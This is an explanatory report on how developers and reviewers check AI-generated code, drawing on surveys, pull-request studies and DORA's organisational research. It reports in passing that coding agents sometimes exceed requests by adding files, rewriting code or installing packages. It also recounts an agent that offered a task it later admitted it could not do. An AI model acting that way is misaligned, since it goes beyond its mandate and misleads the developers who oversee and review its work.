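The survey's figures on effort are more informative. Of the respondents, 59% say that reviewing, testing and correcting AI output takes moderate or substantial effort. Reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code for 38%, and less for 27%. And 61% agree that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable", which a quick look won't catch.

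Sonar also reports that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Teams that pay for a checking tool may be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't show that the tool prevented the outages.

### Why developers check less

Developers check code less carefully when a mistake would matter less. Several of those interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they reviewed production code more rigorously than code for internal or experimental use. Lighter review is sensible while the code remains internal or experimental, but a team that later turns an experiment into a product may ship code that nobody has read closely.

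Time pressure has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that their 25-minute limit led participants to put speed before understanding. One participant finished the task with ChatGPT's help and felt guilty, "like I didn't learn anything". Deadlines at work could plausibly do the same, though developers would have more time to discover mistakes afterwards.

Some people also trust the assistant more than they should. One of Wu's participants said that "ChatGPT is always right" and blamed the prompt for any wrong output. Another spent three minutes checking whether their laptop was broken before suspecting the AI's code. Others were wary even of correct answers, and one searched Google to check a link that ChatGPT had got right.

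In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents generate, and only 2% said they generally found reviewing such code unchallenging. A developer who gets a long change every few minutes has to read faster, skip parts or slow the agent down. Working in small steps, as Huang and colleagues observed, is one way to slow the agent down, but it gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

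### What automated tests leave to the developer

Once a test exists, running it after every change takes very little of the developer's time. An agent can also run the tests and fix what fails, which removes many simple faults before the developer looks at the code.

Suppose that 40 of 100 changes contain a fault and the tests catch 24 of them. The other 76 changes pass, but 16 of those are still faulty. The risk of a fault is much lower in a change that passes, at 21% rather than 40%, but still too high for most software that customers rely on. The remaining faults are also likely to be harder to find, because nobody wrote a test for them.

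Tests written by the agent can also contain the same misunderstanding as its code, in which case they pass even though the code is wrong. Suppose the online shop's discount codes should work until the end of their expiry date, but the agent writes code that rejects them from the start of that day and a test that expects the rejection. A developer who knows what the shop intended could spot the mistake quickly by reading the test, which may be only a few lines long.

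A change can also pass every test and still contain things nobody asked for. Eight of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed said agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unnecessary packages. Tests rarely check for this, but it is easy to see in a diff.

### Whether better models make reading unnecessary

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agents have improved since their study and that their code may need less line-by-line review. Reading less is reasonable, since developers already use plenty of software without reading its code. As faults become rarer, each hour of reading also finds fewer of them, until developers can make better use of that time elsewhere.

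That point depends heavily on how much time a missed fault would waste. In the earlier example of Lijo's stopping rule, a missed fault wasted 600 minutes, and checking was worthwhile until the chance of a fault fell to about 0.85%, or one change in 118. If a fault in a throwaway script wastes only 60 minutes, the threshold is 10%. If one in a payment system wastes 6,000 minutes, it is about 0.08%, or one change in 1,200. The same model could therefore be reliable enough for developers to skip reading its code for the script, but far from reliable enough for them to skip it for the payment system.

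Better models may also lead developers to produce more code. If the share of faulty changes falls from 10% to 5% while a team's monthly changes rise from 100 to 300, the number of faulty changes rises from 10 to 15. The finding that developers can't read code as fast as agents write it shows that reading everything is becoming impractical, not that it is unnecessary.

Developers also read code to understand it. Several developers whom Huang and colleagues interviewed stressed that reviewing production code requires knowing the codebase, and one survey respondent reviewed everything independently because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". A model that makes fewer mistakes does not give developers knowledge of the codebase, although it may be able to explain the code when someone needs to change it.

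None of these studies directly tested whether developers can safely stop reading AI code. Most used older models, so their figures for accepted code and checking time probably make current tools look worse than they are. A direct test would randomly assign changes written by a current agent to be either read in full or only tested, then count the faults that appeared over the following months. Until someone runs such a test, the best-supported approach is to read selectively, starting with code where a fault would do serious damage or would not show up when the program runs.

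## Pull request studies: the work AI code makes for reviewers

When a developer submits an agent's code after a quick look, the colleague who reviews the pull request has to find any remaining faults. The formula for time saved doesn't include this colleague's work. Public projects keep a record of every pull request, so researchers can study reviews on a much larger scale than developers' own checking. But the record contains only what people wrote, so researchers can't tell from it how long reviewers spent reading.

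### What can be counted

Suppose two reviewers each receive a 400-line change. One reads it for an hour, finds nothing wrong and approves it without comment. The other glances at it for a minute and leaves three remarks about variable names. Anyone counting comments would conclude that only the second reviewer did any work. The other common counts have similar problems:

| Count | Why it differs from effort |
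|---|---|
| Comments | Careful reading may produce none, and bots write many of them |
| Review rounds | A round can be a one-word answer or a request to redesign the feature |
| Time to merge | Most of it is usually waiting |
| Merges without review | Somebody may have read the change without leaving a trace |

Bots badly distort the first count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, rather than reviews. The paper's "human review" category also includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), because Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate them from real criticism.

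*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no inline comments, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

### Conversations about agents' code

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 inline review conversations (comment threads attached to particular lines of code) from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. They report that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code.

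The comparison is much smaller than the dataset's size suggests. Only 6,519 conversations (2.3%) began with a person commenting on an agent's code. Another 116,874 began with a person commenting on human-written code, and AI reviewers started the rest.

A "round" here is a single comment. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97 for agent-written code, or one extra comment in every five conversations. That count includes the agent's replies, which appeared in about two thirds of the conversations about its code, so people wrote at most about 1.3 of the 1.97 comments. People wrote nearly all of the 1.76 comments on human-written code, though some of those came from the code's author. The figure therefore doesn't show that reviewers wrote more, let alone that they did 11.8% more work.

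Some of the extra exchanges clearly wasted reviewers' time. In one 16-comment conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do it and only later said it could not create one.

Reviewers also comment differently on agents' code. They asked questions to understand the code in 17% of their opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% for human-written code. They made a suggestion without a question or criticism in 33% of opening comments on agents' code, compared with 12% for human-written code. Reviewers may see the agent as something to instruct, which would explain the difference, but asking fewer questions also means they learn less about why the code looks as it does.

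*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) analysed 19,450 inline review comments on code written by AI agents. The largest group, 38.5%, concerned whether the code did the right thing, including its logic and features. Another 10.3% concerned style, 10% asked for changes to be undone, and 2.9% concerned security. A language model assigned the themes, and one person checked a sample.

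The comments came from 3,177 agent pull requests, an average of about six each. The dataset left out pull requests without inline comments, so this average isn't a good guide to a typical agent pull request. The dataset also mixed comments from people and bots, so the shares don't show what human reviewers care about most.

### Merges without human review

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. AI agents alone reviewed another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

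In projects where the dataset had pull requests from both people and agents, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore partly reflects the projects that agents work in. People's comments did differ, with instructions to agents making up 26% of their comments on agents' code but under 2% on human-written code.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,860 GitHub projects over time. Each project had at least one pull request by an agent and one by a person, and the analysis covered more than two and a half million pull requests up to February 2026. It produced results the researchers couldn't explain, so they turned to 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads and used them to build a theory of code review, which is the main part of their work.

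In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which had held steady at about 14%. The median time to merge an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

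Projects seem to decide whether to review agents' changes partly by risk. Over the whole period, they merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. Skipping review of tests may be unwise, since a wrong test can hide later faults.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at who took part. This table gives the average across projects, so a small project counts as much as a large one:

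| Who reviewed the merged change | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets independent review more often than human code depends on who counts as its author. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, that developer was checking their own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25.4%.

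The second reading is more useful for measuring the burden on colleagues. It also fits the purpose of review at a company like Google, where a second person has to understand the code. People increasingly look at agents' code before merging it, but often no colleague does.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers less reassuring evidence from AI developers' projects, where pull requests with signs of AI use typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few very active people cause it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

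Reviewers can read less carefully even as the share of changes that get reviewed rises. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent code and commented less over time. A project that starts requiring approval for every change could review a larger share of its changes while its reviewers spend less time on each one.

### Why longer conversations and fewer reviews can both occur

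The 11.8% average covers only conversations that a person started. Pull requests merged without review have no such conversations, so they can't lower it.

In the data from Agarwal and colleagues, 50.2% of agent pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. Suppose every pull request with comments has a single conversation of the average length that Zhong and colleagues found. Then 100 agent pull requests would have 50 conversations and about 98 comments, while 100 human ones would have 62 conversations and about 109 comments. Conversations about agents' code are longer, but there would be less discussion overall.

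Selection probably widens the difference in length. If teams quickly merge an agent's simple changes, the ones people discuss will be harder on average. A team therefore can't use either result to estimate how much reviewing it will have to do. It would need both the number of pull requests, which agents increase most easily, and the time people spend on each.

### What evidence reviewers ask for

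Repository records don't show why a reviewer approved a change. Two studies from October 2026 used a survey to find out. Both draw on the same 239 respondents from 31 countries, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Of these respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked each person the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests:

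| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases myself is enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents based their initial trust in human-written code mainly on the author's track record and knowledge of that part of the project. For AI-written code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the tool, but only 32.3% considered the tool's reputation.

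People who had reviewed more AI-authored pull requests reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the association was weak. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether anyone's trust had grown or fallen.

Reviewers rely less on tests as proof that AI-authored code works, but they check those tests more often. To verify complicated logic, 65% run or inspect tests for AI-authored code, compared with 52% for human-authored code. This is probably because agents often write the tests too, and these can share the code's mistakes. About a fifth of respondents rewrite part of the logic themselves to verify AI-authored code, nearly twice the share who do so for human-authored code.

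This doesn't necessarily mean that reviews take longer. On average, respondents named about three ways of verifying complicated logic for both kinds of code. When they ranked review activities by the time each takes, running the code ranked higher for AI-authored changes and reading the description ranked lower, but the rankings don't measure total review time.

Reviewers' behavior may also differ from what they report. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who randomly told 385 developers that a code revision came from a person or from AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted the revision, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. Reviewers may be wary of AI code in general and still approve a faulty change because it is too complicated to follow.

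### Who reviewers think should bear the cost

The other study, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), reports what the same people said about their workload. 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI submissions by newcomers as a major problem.

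Most respondents want the submitter to do more of the work before a reviewer begins. One said, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". Two thirds of respondents expect an AI-authored pull request to pass its tests or other automated checks first, 57% want a clear description and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19% apply the same entry criteria whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

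The most common reason to postpone or skip a review, cited by 65% of respondents, was a vague or generic AI-written description. Half would put off a very large pull request that nobody had split into parts. Submitters can fix both problems easily, but when they don't, the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change from the code. Some respondents also said they had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. That saves time, but a newcomer who did understand the code may miss useful advice.

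The effect of AI authorship depended on the kind of change. Respondents said how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its checks. For small cleanups, the share likely to accept fell from 86% with a human author to 74% with AI. It fell from 52% to 20% for restructuring that shouldn't alter behaviour, and from 8% to 5% for security-sensitive code. Rahman and colleagues consider these differences upper bounds because the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently.

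The sample may overstate the pressure on reviewers. The researchers found about 3,900 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses, and people annoyed by AI submissions had more reason to answer. Many respondents came from open-source projects, where a stranger can send code and disappear. In a company, the submitter usually has to keep working with the reviewer and may have to fix any faults in the code. Some projects now have written rules on submitters' responsibilities.

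### Instant merges and abandoned changes

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, describe two groups among 33,707 agent pull requests. The first, 28.3% of the total, was merged within a minute. The rest needed more interaction, and some ended with a reviewer's feedback unanswered.

OpenAI's Codex produced about 98% of the instant merges. It accounted for nearly two thirds of the dataset, and 42.9% of its pull requests were merged instantly, compared with 2.9% for Claude, 1% for Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. Nobody can review much code in a minute, but the developer may have read it in Codex before opening the pull request. The instant merges probably reflect how people use Codex more than which tasks agents do well.

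Abandonment was less common than the summary of Dao and colleagues' paper suggests. They counted a pull request as abandoned if a person gave feedback, no new commit followed for more than 14 days, and the project rejected it. This happened to 3.8% of the 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, or about 90. The agent may not be to blame for all of these, since the person who started it may have lost interest. Of the pull requests that weren't merged instantly, 68.7% were accepted.

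### Predicting effort from size and files

Dao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which 20% of pull requests will take the most effort to review. The model uses information available when a pull request opens, such as the number of lines, the files it changes and whether the description includes a plan.

They measured the model's performance with AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen low-effort one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.96 when they trained it on older pull requests and tested it on newer ones. It scored 0.83 on projects that weren't in its training data.

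Size alone scored 0.93 in the first test but only 0.65 on unfamiliar projects. A large change in one project may be routine in another, so a team using such a model should train it on the team's own history. A model that read only the description scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

If reviewers flagged the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort, they would catch 69% of the high-effort ones. The flag works badly for small changes, though. Only 3.5% of flagged pull requests with fewer than 51 changed lines turned out to be high-effort, compared with about half of those with 124 to 324 lines.

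This study measures effort by the number of reviews and comments. A 2,000-line change that somebody approves without reading would count as almost no effort, while a short change that starts an argument about naming would count as a lot. The model can therefore help teams plan by predicting where discussion will happen, but it can't identify which changes need careful reading. A team that used it to skip reviews could miss a two-line mistake in its payment code.

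### AI reviewers

Since agents can write more code than people can read, an obvious remedy is to have AI review it too. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, tested this idea on 3,109 agent pull requests with inline comments. They compared those that only automated reviewers had commented on with those that only people had commented on, leaving out any that someone had formally approved or rejected:

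| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them. That may be good advice, but the merge rates are weak evidence for it. People choose which pull requests to spend time on, and they may ignore the ones they don't want. Those pull requests would get only automated comments and rarely be merged, even if the automated review was excellent. A reviewer who finds serious faults should also lower the merge rate.

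The study also looked for signs that useless comments had led people to abandon pull requests. In 60% of the 98 closed pull requests with only automated reviewers, fewer than a third of the comments concerned serious matters such as crashes, security or poor design. But the study did not analyse comments on merged pull requests, and those comments may have been just as bad. Several of the automated reviewers were security scanners or style checkers rather than general AI reviewers.

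Zhong and colleagues measured usefulness more directly by checking whether developers adopted the code that reviewers suggested. Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people and 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI reviewers, or about 14,500 from each group. But for each AI suggestion they adopted, they had to deal with about five others that they didn't.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI review suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24% the developer fixed the code another way, so the AI reviewer may have found a real problem. Nearly all the AI reviews in this data were of human-written code. Only 928 conversations began with an AI reviewing an agent's code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own code.

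Over 95% of the AI reviewers' opening comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also asked why the code was needed, explained project conventions and pointed to existing examples, which AI reviewers rarely did. Developers adopted 76% of the suggestions that shared this kind of knowledge, the highest rate of any type.

A more recent test, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), compares AI reviewers with people on the same pull requests, which avoids the selection problem in the merge rates. The researchers gave three AI review products 446 pull requests as they stood when people reviewed them. Two human judges then searched the AI reviews for each valid concern the original reviewers had raised, and had to quote the passage where the AI raised it. The AI reviewers fell short, as the title indicates, but the pull requests all changed instruction files for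 agents. Judging these changes takes knowledge of how a project works, so AI reviewers may do better on ordinary code. The method also gives the AI reviewers no credit for finding valid problems that people missed.

Teams have good reason to use AI reviewers as an additional check, provided they turn off the kinds of comments that developers keep ignoring. The case for replacing human reviewers is much weaker, because an AI reviewer can find faults, but a review by a colleague also gives a second person on the team an understanding of the code.

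### Delivery surveys and vendor figures

JetBrains' October 2026 report covers CI/CD, the automated systems that build, test and release software. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 48.8% of the organisations surveyed used AI for at least one related task, such as reviewing code or diagnosing a failed build. Only 8% ran AI directly within a build or test. Teams using AI said that the volume of generated changes slows reviews and makes reliability hard to assess, but Pogorelec doesn't give the percentage of teams that reported this.

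An earlier survey from JetBrains (2026) found that 73% of organisations used no AI in CI/CD. The apparent rise in use from 27% to 48.8% may partly come from a broader question, since the newer figure includes tasks around the pipeline, such as code review. JetBrains sells a CI/CD product and recruited respondents for a CI/CD survey in July 2026 through an open invitation on that product's blog, with a prize draw, so the results may not be typical of software companies.

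*The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), by CircleCI, which sells CI/CD services, uses data on activity rather than opinions. It reports that the median team's throughput rose 15% on feature branches, where developers work on changes, but fell 7% on the main branch. CircleCI attributes this to difficulties in reviewing and integrating AI-generated code. That is plausible, but an agent that saves its work more often could also increase activity on a feature branch without producing more finished changes.

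Articles about this bottleneck often repeat two other figures, 98% more pull requests and 91% longer reviews. Both come from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering data. Some web pages wrongly credit them to DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery.

Pull requests waiting longer for a reviewer probably explains most of the 91% increase in review time. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of six pull requests a day. If 12 arrive instead, the work takes four hours rather than two, and the last pull request waits about twice as long, even though each one still takes 20 minutes to read. If reviewers had read 98% more pull requests and spent 91% longer on each, their total reading time would have almost quadrupled, and few teams could find that much time.

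### How often a maintainer would merge a model's change

If agents wrote better code, reviewers would have less to correct. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. This is a stricter standard than passing tests, because a maintainer may reject code that works but is hard to understand or doesn't suit the project.

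In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. About half of the model's changes on these tasks still fell short of what a maintainer would merge. The score doesn't show how much work those changes would need, which could range from renaming a variable to starting again. It also isn't comparable with the 68.7% acceptance rate in the data from Dao and colleagues, because developers in that data chose their own tasks and could revise the code after a reviewer's comments.

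## Organisational studies: from individual use to a team's way of working

If agents wrote better code, reviewers would have less to correct, but a company would still have to decide which tools its developers may use, what counts as a proper check and how many releases its test systems can handle. A developer can rarely decide these things alone. Organisational studies try to find out which of these arrangements matter, mostly by asking employees.

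One of the largest of these studies is the annual survey by Google's DORA programme. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) between 13 June and 21 July 2025, and DORA also held 78 in-depth interviews. Google sells AI coding tools and cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. In July 2026 the programme's home page, *Get better at getting better*, listed a report on return on investment as its latest, so the 2025 survey was still the newest annual one.

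### 90% or 95%

The summary of the 2025 report says 95% of respondents rely on AI, but the chapter on adoption says 90% use it at work. Google's announcement of the results, *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025), also gives 90%.

The 95% figure probably comes from a follow-up question to people who use AI, 5% of whom said they did not rely on it at all. If so, it is a share of users, equal to about 86% of all respondents. DORA (2025) published a list of corrections two days after the announcement, but the 95% isn't on it. The summary also gives both 90% and 94% as the share of organisations with internal platforms (shared systems for building and running software), so the chapters are a safer source.

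TechTarget (2025) reports 76% adoption in 2024. The rise to 90% is 14 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms, though Salva calls it a 14% increase.

The 90% figure is good evidence that individual use of AI was normal by mid-2025, but it doesn't show how many teams had agreed on a way of working with it. Using AI "at work" can mean as little as a product manager having a chatbot tidy up an email. Only 7% of AI users said they always turn to AI when they have a problem to solve, and 61% of respondents had never used an agent that works largely unsupervised.

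### More releases and more failures

DORA's measure of throughput combines how quickly a finished change reaches users, how often a team releases software and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Its measure of instability combines the share of releases that need urgent repair with the share that are unplanned and caused by an earlier problem.

In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In the 2025 survey, people with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput, but still more instability. They also reported better code, products and team performance, with no difference in burnout or friction at work.

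Throughput and instability can easily rise together. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that goes from 50 releases a year to 56, while the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. Releases increase by 12%, but failures increase by 34%, from 2.5 a year to about 3.4. If each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the extra failures cost $344,000 a year.

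DORA found no evidence that instability does less damage where AI adoption is higher. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA tested this because a fast team might tolerate more failures if it can also fix them faster.

The improvement in throughput since 2024 may show that people have learned to use AI better, as DORA suggests. But the survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, and DORA used a new measure of adoption in 2025, so changes in who answered or in how DORA counted adoption could explain part of the improvement.

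The 2025 measure also makes the results harder to interpret. DORA scored each person's adoption by asking how much they rely on AI, how much they trust the quality of its output, and how often they turn to it when they have a task. The answers describe one person's attitude and habits, not how a team works. Someone with a generally positive view of AI is likely to say both that they trust its output and that their code is good. That would produce a link between adoption and code quality even if AI had not changed the code.

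### Does AI amplify strengths and weaknesses?

DORA's main conclusion is that AI is an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. To test this, researchers have to compare AI's effect in strong organisations with its effect in weak ones.

Suppose that companies with poor internal platforms score 50 out of 100 for performance whether their staff use AI lightly or heavily. Companies with good platforms score 60 with light use and 70 with heavy use. Heavy use is associated with a ten-point gain at companies with good platforms and no gain at the others, a difference that statisticians call an interaction.

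DORA used its interviews, expert opinion and earlier research to draw up a long list of organisational capabilities that might interact with AI in this way. It put 15 of them in the survey and found substantial evidence of an interaction for seven:

| Capability | What the survey measured | What AI adoption went with when the capability was strong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and communicated AI stance | Whether the organisation expects AI use, supports experiments and makes clear which tools and rules apply | More effective individuals, better organisational performance, less friction |
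| Healthy data ecosystems | Whether internal data is good, easy to reach and in one place | Better organisational performance |
| AI-accessible internal data | Whether AI tools can draw on company information | More effective individuals, better code |
| Strong version control practices | How often people save changes and how often they undo them | More effective individuals (saving), better team performance (undoing) |
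| Working in small batches | Lines per change, changes per release and time per task | Better products and less friction, but a smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
| User-centric focus | Whether the team puts its users first | Better team performance |
| Quality internal platforms | How many of 12 desirable features the platform has | Better organisational performance, but more friction |

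The evidence that AI amplifies the strengths of well-organised companies is stronger than the evidence that it amplifies the problems of badly organised ones. Several capabilities go with a larger benefit from AI, but user-centric focus is the only one without which AI adoption went with worse team performance. For most of the others, the benefit was too small to detect when the capability was weak. It would be more accurate to say that badly organised companies benefit less from AI than to say that AI makes them worse.

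Stability is a more serious gap in DORA's capabilities model. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput "often at the cost of stability if your foundation isn't solid". But none of the model's interactions concerns stability, so it doesn't show that a company with all seven capabilities would avoid the extra failures. Good internal platforms were associated with slightly more instability. DORA thinks this may be because they make failures easy to reverse, so teams take more risks.

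### Why one survey cannot establish the cause

The 2025 report's summary calls the seven capabilities "proven to amplify" AI's benefits. But according to a footnote in the same report, DORA now prefers to speak of comparisons between people rather than effects, because its data show a pattern but not its cause.

DORA compares people who are similar on the factors it measured. In the invented example, companies with good platforms might also have better engineers, who would get more out of AI on any platform. If the survey doesn't measure engineers' ability, the analysis wrongly attributes its effect to the platform. Another company that spends a year building the same platform would then gain much less than ten points. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that has profited from AI has more money to spend on its platform. A survey that asks about everything in the same month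 can't show which came first.

Some of the interactions may also look convincing only by chance, because 15 candidate capabilities and ten outcomes gave up to 150 combinations in which one could appear. DORA plans to keep testing and revising the model, which should help to remove false ones.

Stronger evidence would come from giving randomly chosen teams a better platform or more training and comparing them with the rest. Until somebody does this, the seven capabilities are a sensible list to look at. Most of them, such as small changes and well-organised internal data, are worth having even without AI.

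### What the 451% figure means

DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) reports that organisations with acceptable-use policies for AI "show a 451% increase in AI adoption" compared with those without. Google Cloud repeats the figure in its advice to companies.

For *Helping developers adopt generative AI*, Villalba, DeBellis and Harvey surveyed about 1,000 developers and people in similar roles. Each respondent estimated what percentage of their team's work AI had supported over the past three months, and rated how far their organisation had followed various strategies, such as having a clear AI policy or giving people time to learn. The researchers then used a statistical model to compare a team with no AI policy with one that had a thorough policy, adjusting for the organisation's size and industry, the respondent's experience with AI and the other strategies.

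A 451% increase means about 5.5 times as much. If AI supports 10% of the work in a team without a policy, it would support about 55% in a similar team with a thorough one. The figure doesn't measure how many companies or developers adopt AI.

The 5.5 multiplier also can't apply to most companies that already use AI. It only works if AI supports less than about 18% of a team's work at the start, since 5.5 times 20% would be 110%. A company that replaces a vague policy with a clearer one also moves only part of the way between the model's two extremes.

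The survey asked separately about policies on when and where to use AI. Villalba and colleagues were very uncertain about the effect of these policies, and say they may reduce adoption in the near term. This makes the 451% figure hard to apply in practice. The model estimates the effect of a clear AI policy while holding guidelines on when and where to use AI constant, but a clear policy usually includes those guidelines.

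Heavy AI use may also lead to a policy instead of resulting from one. Managers have little reason to write rules for a tool nobody uses, but may write them quickly once half the staff use it.

More adoption isn't always the right goal for a policy. If new rules stop people from pasting customer records into a chatbot, AI use may fall and the policy will have worked. Villalba and colleagues similarly note that lower use could be a sign of thoughtful discretion.

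DORA's later measure of a "clear and communicated AI stance" has a related weakness. DORA says it measures how clear a company's position is, not what the position is, but two of the four questions ask whether the company expects people to use AI and whether it supports them in experimenting with it. A company that clearly banned AI and told everyone about the ban would score badly on both.

### The predicted dip in productivity

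DORA's report on return on investment predicts that productivity in most organisations will follow a J-shaped curve, falling when they first adopt AI and then rising above its starting level. The report gives three reasons for the initial fall: people need time to learn the tools, they have to review more code that they don't fully trust, and testing and approval have to adapt to more changes.

These reasons are plausible and match what other studies have found about checking, but the size and length of the dip are assumptions. DORA's calculator uses a 15% drop for three months, and the report says the real depth and duration are unpredictable. The show notes for the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) omit this caveat and say the report describes a dip in the first one to three months.

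The report's main example is a company with 500 technical staff who cost $176,000 each per year. All the figures are for the first year:

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and usage fees | $330 per person | $165,000 |
| Training | $9,600 per person | $4,800,000 |
| Infrastructure | | $100,000 |
| Productivity dip | 15% for three months | $3,300,000 |
| **Total cost** | | **$8,365,000** |
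| Time saved | Equivalent to 12.5% of staff costs | $11,000,000 |
| Extra features | Six, of which a third succeed and each add 0.5% to revenue of $100 million | $990,000 |
| Extra downtime | Failure rate rises from 5% to 6% | −$344,000 |
| **Total benefit** | | **about $11,650,000** |

In DORA's example, the benefit exceeds the cost by 39%, but this return depends heavily on the assumptions. It would fall to about zero if the dip lasted six months instead of three, or if people saved just under 9% of their time instead of 12.5%. The report itself cites Stanford research in which AI often raised productivity by 10% or less on complex older code.

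The calculator also seems to count some of the benefit twice. It values the time saved over a full year, including the three months when it assumes people are less productive. If the savings began only after those three months, the return would fall from 39% to about 6%.

DORA is open about most of this. It describes the result as a high-uncertainty estimate meant to start a conversation, and recommends testing optimistic and pessimistic cases. DORA wrote the report with a Google Cloud consulting team, which offers to help companies with the same calculations.

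The example is more useful for showing where the money might go. DORA assumes that licences and usage fees make up only 2% of the cost, while training and lost productivity make up 97%, so a company that budgets only for licences would leave out nearly all of the expected cost.

A manager who expects a dip may also take bad results as a sign that everything is going to plan. In the early months, a tool that will eventually improve results looks the same as one that never will. It would be safer for the company to decide in advance how deep a dip it will accept, how long the dip may last and what it will do if the dip lasts longer.

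DORA's own surveys suggest that the dip may last longer than three months. The ROI report describes higher instability as a temporary part of the dip, but DORA found it in both 2024 and 2025, and the median AI user in the 2025 survey had 16 months of experience. Villalba and colleagues found that people's reliance on AI peaks after about 15 to 20 months.

### What was missing in particular companies

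The case studies in DORA's 2025 report are short, and most come from people with a stake in the outcome. They can't show how common a problem is, but they are still useful for seeing how problems arise, because companies with the same kind of tool ran into different obstacles.

Adidas tried generative AI in a division with nearly a thousand developers. Teams that could change and test their software independently reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%. Teams whose software was closely tied to the company's central business systems had to wait longer for feedback and gained little or nothing. Adidas measured the gains partly by counting commits and pull requests, which can rise without more work getting done. But both groups had AI, so the difference between them suggests that slow feedback, rather than the tool, was the limiting factor.

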